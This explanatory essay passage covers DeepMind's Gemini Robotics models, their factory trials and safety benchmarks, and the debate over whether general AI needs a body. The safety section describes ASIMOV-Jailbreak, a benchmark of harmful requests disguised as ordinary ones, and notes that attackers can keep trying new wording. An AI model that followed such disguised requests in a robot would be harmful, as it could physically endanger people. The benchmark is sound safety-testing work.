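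Her example of the brain at work was a project with the robot maker Boston Dynamics, whose four-legged robot Spot had to read a small gauge. The model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, had to call a software tool to magnify the image and then reason about what the needle showed. According to TestingCatalog's *Google DeepMind releases Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, the collaboration also covered sight glasses, the small windows that show the level of liquid in a tank. When it released the model in April 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) said the model could also call tools such as Google Search. Reading gauges is useful for inspecting factories, but it requires no dexterity, so the example is evidence about the brain and not the spine.

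Hadsell described this work at RAAIS, but there is little evidence that she led it. Carolina Parada has been the public face of Gemini Robotics and wrote the announcements of its last two major versions. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) credits a team of well over 100 people and thanks four others for their leadership and support. Hadsell is in neither list. There is more continuity among the staff, since seven of RoboCat's nine joint first authors are on the team.

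### From the laboratory to a car factory

Parada announced Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026. Earlier versions had controlled only a humanoid's upper body, but this one could make Apptronik's Apollo 2 robot walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf. It could also tie knots with a five-fingered hand. The reasoning model could manage tasks lasting several minutes and coordinate different robots. Parada acknowledged that the robots needed to move faster, and The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* noted that, by DeepMind's own figures, they were slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks.

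Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced the newest version, a VLA, on 10 November. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs and tying a bow on a gift box. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese technology report, gives some of the results. Success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% with the previous model to 93%, at taking down a hanging mug from 29% to 75%, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%.

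DeepMind's headline figure was a relative improvement of 30% to 100%, depending on the type of task. The mug result is a relative improvement of about 160%, so that range must describe averages over groups of tasks. The three examples are probably among the best results. Even so, going from never closing a toolbox to nearly always closing it is a real change, and sweeping involves messy contact that simulators handle badly.

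DeepMind also tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. The reasoning model tracked the overall job while the VLA moved the arms and hands, and they succeeded 96% of the time. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said performance had improved markedly after a few more weeks of training and dropped only slightly on the real line, according to 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*.

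This was a proof of concept, and DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials or how fast the robot worked. If the 96% success rate is per bracket, not per container, and a container needs ten brackets, the robot would fill only about two-thirds of containers without a mistake. The model also needed weeks of training for one job, which makes it a good specialist but not the general-purpose machine Hadsell described as the goal.

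Most of these numbers come from DeepMind or its partners, and outside work is scarcer. One outside project, CLIFT, used Google's hosted training service to turn a robot's failures into new training examples for the On-Device model, a version of Gemini Robotics that runs on the robot. CLIFT reported near-perfect performance after two rounds on several tasks that required precise contact. Like RoboCat, the model improved through retraining between periods of work.

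### Moving skills between robots

Cross-embodiment learning uses data from one type of robot to improve the control of another. According to Air Street Press, Hadsell said combining it with data from world models improves performance "for free", presumably because nobody has to make new recordings.

RoboCat's results suggest that the new robot has to be fairly familiar to the model for this to work. In simulation, the narrower version could stack a set of objects with a Sawyer arm although it had been trained on that set only with a Panda. Bousmalis and colleagues attributed this to its training on stacking other objects with the Sawyer. But the same model failed to transfer a different stacking task between the two arms, and it could not perform any tasks with the KUKA until it had been trained on demonstrations from that arm.

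Newer models seem to need fewer demonstrations. Parada wrote that the latest On-Device model could adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with under 200 examples, even if the robot had a very different shape and sensors. She did not give success rates, so this result can't be compared directly with RoboCat's 86% after 1,000 demonstrations. Still, 200 demonstrations can be collected in an afternoon for many tasks, so it hardly matters that the model needs some for a new robot.

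### Testing for physical danger

A robot that follows almost any spoken instruction can also follow a dangerous one. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes three kinds of safeguard, semantic, physical and operational, and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese because each has holes, but together they should stop most accidents. Semantic safety means understanding what could cause harm, such as leaving a soft toy on a hot stove.

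DeepMind tests this with a series of benchmarks named after Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots obeyed written laws. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first benchmark and proposed giving robots a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that a model drafts from examples of undesirable situations. Automatically amending one constitution raised the model's agreement with the benchmark's answers from 68.7% to 80.6%.

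In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues added a second version that tests models on everyday physical risks, such as lifting a box that may be too heavy or handing hot coffee to a child. ASIMOV-Agentic, which came with Gemini Robotics 2, tests whether the reasoning model refuses to give the VLA unsafe commands and asks a person for help when it is unsure.

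The latest benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, contains hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Argon is a general-purpose Gemini model, so its score does not show how safe Gemini Robotics 2.5 is. The test set is also public and fixed, whereas a real attacker can keep trying new wording.

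These benchmarks mainly test the brain's judgement, but the spine can cause harm without a malicious request. To protect the laptop in the Veo study, the system would have had to detect the scissors inside it and stop the arm in time, which a filter for harmful requests would not have done.

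## Does general AI need a body?

Google DeepMind builds its robot models on Gemini, which learned about cups and scissors from text, pictures and video before it controlled any robot. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), by the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, makes a classic case that the field should start with a body instead. Later arguments that intelligence requires a body often resemble it.

### Learning by acting

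AI researchers at the time typically wrote down facts about the world as symbols and programmed rules for reasoning about them. Brooks objected that a symbol such as CUP means something only to the programmer. He thought a system's concepts had to be grounded, or connected to the world through sensors and motors. His mobile robots reacted directly to what they sensed, without a central model of the room.

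In 1991 Brooks also argued from evolution. Human-level intelligence grew gradually out of abilities that other animals still have, and he suggested that these abilities may constrain how higher thought can be organised. He also accused his colleagues of skipping most of the problem by assuming that the senses would somehow supply a tidy model of the world, then working on planning inside that model.

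Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher at Berkeley, makes a similar argument from child development. Babies look, reach and grasp long before they talk, so they have some idea of objects, weight and cause by the time they learn the words. A model that starts with words may learn to use "heavy" correctly without learning what lifting something heavy involves.

The best reason to think that acting teaches what watching cannot is that acting can show what causes what. Someone who watches a barometer will notice that the needle falls before storms. If they push the needle down by hand and the weather stays fine, they learn that the needle does not cause storms. Roy and colleagues suggested that this loop between acting and inferring may be what lets an agent reliably predict the effects of its actions.

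But a learner can also watch somebody else push the needle, and the internet is full of videos of people pushing, dropping and breaking things. People born with severe motor disabilities can develop normal intelligence, even though they may never have handled many objects. Acting is probably the quickest way to learn about causes, but it isn't the only way.

Yann LeCun, Hadsell's doctoral supervisor, has a different objection, that text provides too little information. In 2024 he estimated that a large language model trains on about 20 trillion bytes of text, while a four-year-old has taken in about 1,000 trillion bytes through the eyes, some 50 times as much. This assumes 16,000 waking hours and two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes per second. LeCun later used a lower rate per fibre, which made the two totals about equal. Children born blind also grow up intelligent, so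 the amount of visual data can't fully explain intelligence. Video is the obvious way to give models more information than text provides, and recording it requires a camera but not a body.

### Learning by watching

In a July 2025 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*), Demis Hassabis said that five or ten years earlier he would have expected an AI system to need a robot, or at least simulated actions, to understand intuitive physics. For example, it would need to know that a glass pushed off a table may shatter and spill. Veo 3, DeepMind's video generator, changed his mind because it could produce convincing liquids, materials and lighting after training on videos. He was surprised that it seemed possible to understand such things "through passive observation".

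Hassabis used the word "understanding" in a modest sense. Veo 3 could predict coherent frames for about eight seconds, with faults that were hard to spot at a glance. He compared this to a child's grasp of physics.

A robot needs more than that. Another DeepMind group built a robot simulator from the older Veo 2, and it had trouble simulating contact even after training on robot recordings. Watching seems to teach a model how things usually move, but much less about how hard to squeeze them. Hassabis's evidence therefore counts against the claim that all physical understanding comes from acting, but not against the narrower claim that precise control comes from acting.

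### Mathematics without a body

Abstract reasoning is harder to explain if intelligence requires a body. In the same interview Hassabis mentioned DeepMind's AlphaProof, which had reached silver-medal standard in 2024 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The olympiad sets new problems every year, so remembering old answers is not enough. In July 2025 newer systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard.

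These results show that a system without a body can reason about new problems as well as very able people. Brooks may have been right about how animals became intelligent, but machines did not have to become intelligent in the same way.

A defender of embodiment can reply that these models learned from people who have bodies. People used the word "heavy" sensibly in the training text because they had lifted things. This is a fair point about where the knowledge came from, but if a model can learn such concepts from text, it does not need a body of its own.

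We can learn little about physical skill from the results, since proving a theorem involves no friction. They also don't show that a system can manage without acting. AlphaProof learned by trying proofs and seeing which ones proof-checking software accepted. This is similar to the loop that Roy and colleagues considered so important, but without a physical body.

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, took roughly this position in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argued that imitating human data cannot produce superhuman ability in many important areas, and that agents will have to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Their example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated another hundred million by interacting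 with proof-checking software.

Without such contact, Silver and Sutton wrote, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". A model trained on the ideas of 300 years ago would have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and people moved past Newton by doing experiments. But the agents they describe mostly act through computers, by running code, reading sensors, pointing telescopes or operating a laboratory's robot arm remotely. Their proposal keeps the most plausible part of Brooks's case, that intelligence needs contact with something that can prove it wrong, but doesn't require each system to have its own body.

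### Which definitions count physical skill?

Even if a system can become generally intelligent without a body, it might not count as fully general until it can use one, depending on how general AI is defined.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out Google DeepMind's best-known scheme for measuring progress toward AGI. A "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Under this scheme, physical ability makes a system more general but is not required. Morris and colleagues allowed that a system might need a body to learn some of the skills that cognitive tasks require.

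Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, called the exclusion of physical tasks an unexplained choice. They argued that physical tasks are no harder to specify than mental ones, and that preferring mental tasks is a judgement about which work matters. They contrasted this exclusion with a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which requires a machine to enter an average American home and make coffee. Morris and colleagues did point out that most definitions leave out physical tasks and that robots lag behind other AI. But the lag is a poor reason to exclude physical tasks, because a measure of generality should include tasks machines do badly.

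Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) gave a better reason in *A Definition of AGI*. They defined AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scored it across ten equally weighted areas, such as reasoning, memory and vision. They left out motor skills and touch because they wanted to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". But dexterity doesn't depend only on hardware. With the same type of arm, RoboCat learned from demonstrations to stack blocks that it had always failed to stack before. Hendrycks and colleagues also include a little on-screen motor skill, since they count reaction time and the ability to move a mouse pointer.

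Google DeepMind's own position has become less clear. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), three of whom had also worked on the 2023 scheme, divided general intelligence into ten faculties. One faculty is "generation", the ability to produce outputs, which includes control of "a body or robotic actuators" as well as writing and speech. They wrote that a generally intelligent system should be expected to have the abilities on their list. But they proposed one score per faculty and did not settle how to calculate it. If the score is a simple average, a system's strong writing could offset a complete lack of motor control.

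Hassabis's standard for general AI is that it match all the cognitive functions of the brain, which he calls a high bar. In the 2025 interview he suggested testing a system on tens of thousands of cognitive tasks, then giving a few hundred leading experts a month or two to look for flaws. He would also want to see it do something like derive relativity from what people knew in 1900, or invent a game as deep as Go. None of these examples needs hands, although controlling movement is a large part of what a brain does.

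Suppose a system outperforms nearly every adult at anything involving text, images, sound or computers, and can learn new tasks of this kind, but cannot control a robot. The definitions disagree about it:

| Definition | Does it require physical skill? | Is the system AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | No, though physical skill adds generality | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No, apart from moving a pointer | Yes |
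| Hassabis | Only if movement counts as cognitive | Probably |
| Burnell and colleagues | Motor control is one expected ability among many | Depends on the scoring |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Yes | No |

Some researchers avoid the dispute by giving the physical version its own name. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, defines "physical AGI" as a system that combines broad understanding with reliable action in the physical world and solves unfamiliar problems about as well as capable humans. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) proposes five levels of embodied AGI, modelled on those for self-driving cars. Hadsell's reported goal for robotics, machines that can take on any task a human can do, is close to physical AGI, but she has not said that AGI itself must include it.

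Separate names seem sensible because the definition changes what a forecast means. A prediction of AGI by 2030 implies little about plumbers' jobs if the definition leaves out physical work. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) points out that a system could score 95% on a test like that of Hendrycks and colleagues and still be unable to find its way around a real building.

### Moravec's paradox

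The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could play checkers as well as adults but could not match a one-year-old's perception and movement. Researchers call this mismatch Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that movement feels effortless because natural selection has been refining it for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people find it hard.

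The contrast has since grown. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad in 2025, but DeepMind's newest robot model, released in November 2026, still failed about half the time at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

Lambert (2023), in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?*, noted that the paradox rests on observation, not theory. It may hold because control is inherently harder than reasoning, or because people wrote down their reasoning but never recorded the forces in their fingers. Lambert found some merit in both explanations. He thought that subtle movements require drastically more computation and insight, and that researchers usually have to create robot data rather than simply scrape it from the web.

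If a lack of data is the main problem, the paradox should fade as companies collect more. Machines became good at recognising objects once they had millions of labelled pictures, which fits that explanation. The evidence on movement is mixed. Doubling RoboCat's demonstrations helped a lot with lifting a gear, but very little with fitting shapes into holes.

### What robots demand

Robots could be a useful test of learning methods even if AGI never needs a body. A household robot has to learn from few examples, because each attempt takes time. It has to act in real time, for example to catch a falling glass. It also has to fail safely and remember what it has learned while learning new things. Roy and colleagues added that the robot's surroundings and goals keep changing, so its training data never fully matches what it meets later. By their standard, a system is truly autonomous only if it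 can keep working until almost every assumption built into it has proved false.

Other systems face some of these demands too. Hadsell's Pong example showed that the memory problem can arise without a robot. The long-lived agents that Silver and Sutton want would need to learn over months or years, which ordinary chatbots do not do. Their examples include a health assistant that judges its advice by the user's sleep and resting heart rate. It would get feedback slowly and from one person, so it would be short of data for much the same reason as a robot. Silver and Sutton also suggested that waiting for physical results, as in drug trials, could act as a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement.

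Software agents can also do lasting damage, for instance by deleting a company's records. Silver and Sutton acknowledged that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods. But software agents rarely have to adjust a grip within a few hundredths of a second, using a hand that may be slightly worn.

A simulated world can imitate all of these conditions. Its designers can limit the number of attempts, keep time running without pauses and make the consequences of a fall permanent. But they can also relax these rules when progress stalls, which they can't do with the physics a real robot faces. A simulation also contains only the surprises that its designers or their training data put into it.

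Testing on real robots is slow and expensive, and a bad result may reflect the hardware instead of the learning method. DeepMind's soccer robots, for example, played differently depending on their battery charge. Researchers can also avoid the hardest part of the test, as RoboCat's developers did when they retrained on old data instead of solving catastrophic forgetting.

Recent robotics history gives less support to the stronger claim by Roy and colleagues that embodied intelligence drives progress in machine learning as a whole. Lambert traced how Google's robot systems moved from trial-and-error learning to imitating demonstrations between 2018 and 2023, and then to RT-2, a large vision-language model fine-tuned to control a robot. The biggest recent advance in robot learning therefore came from models trained on text and images rather than from robots.
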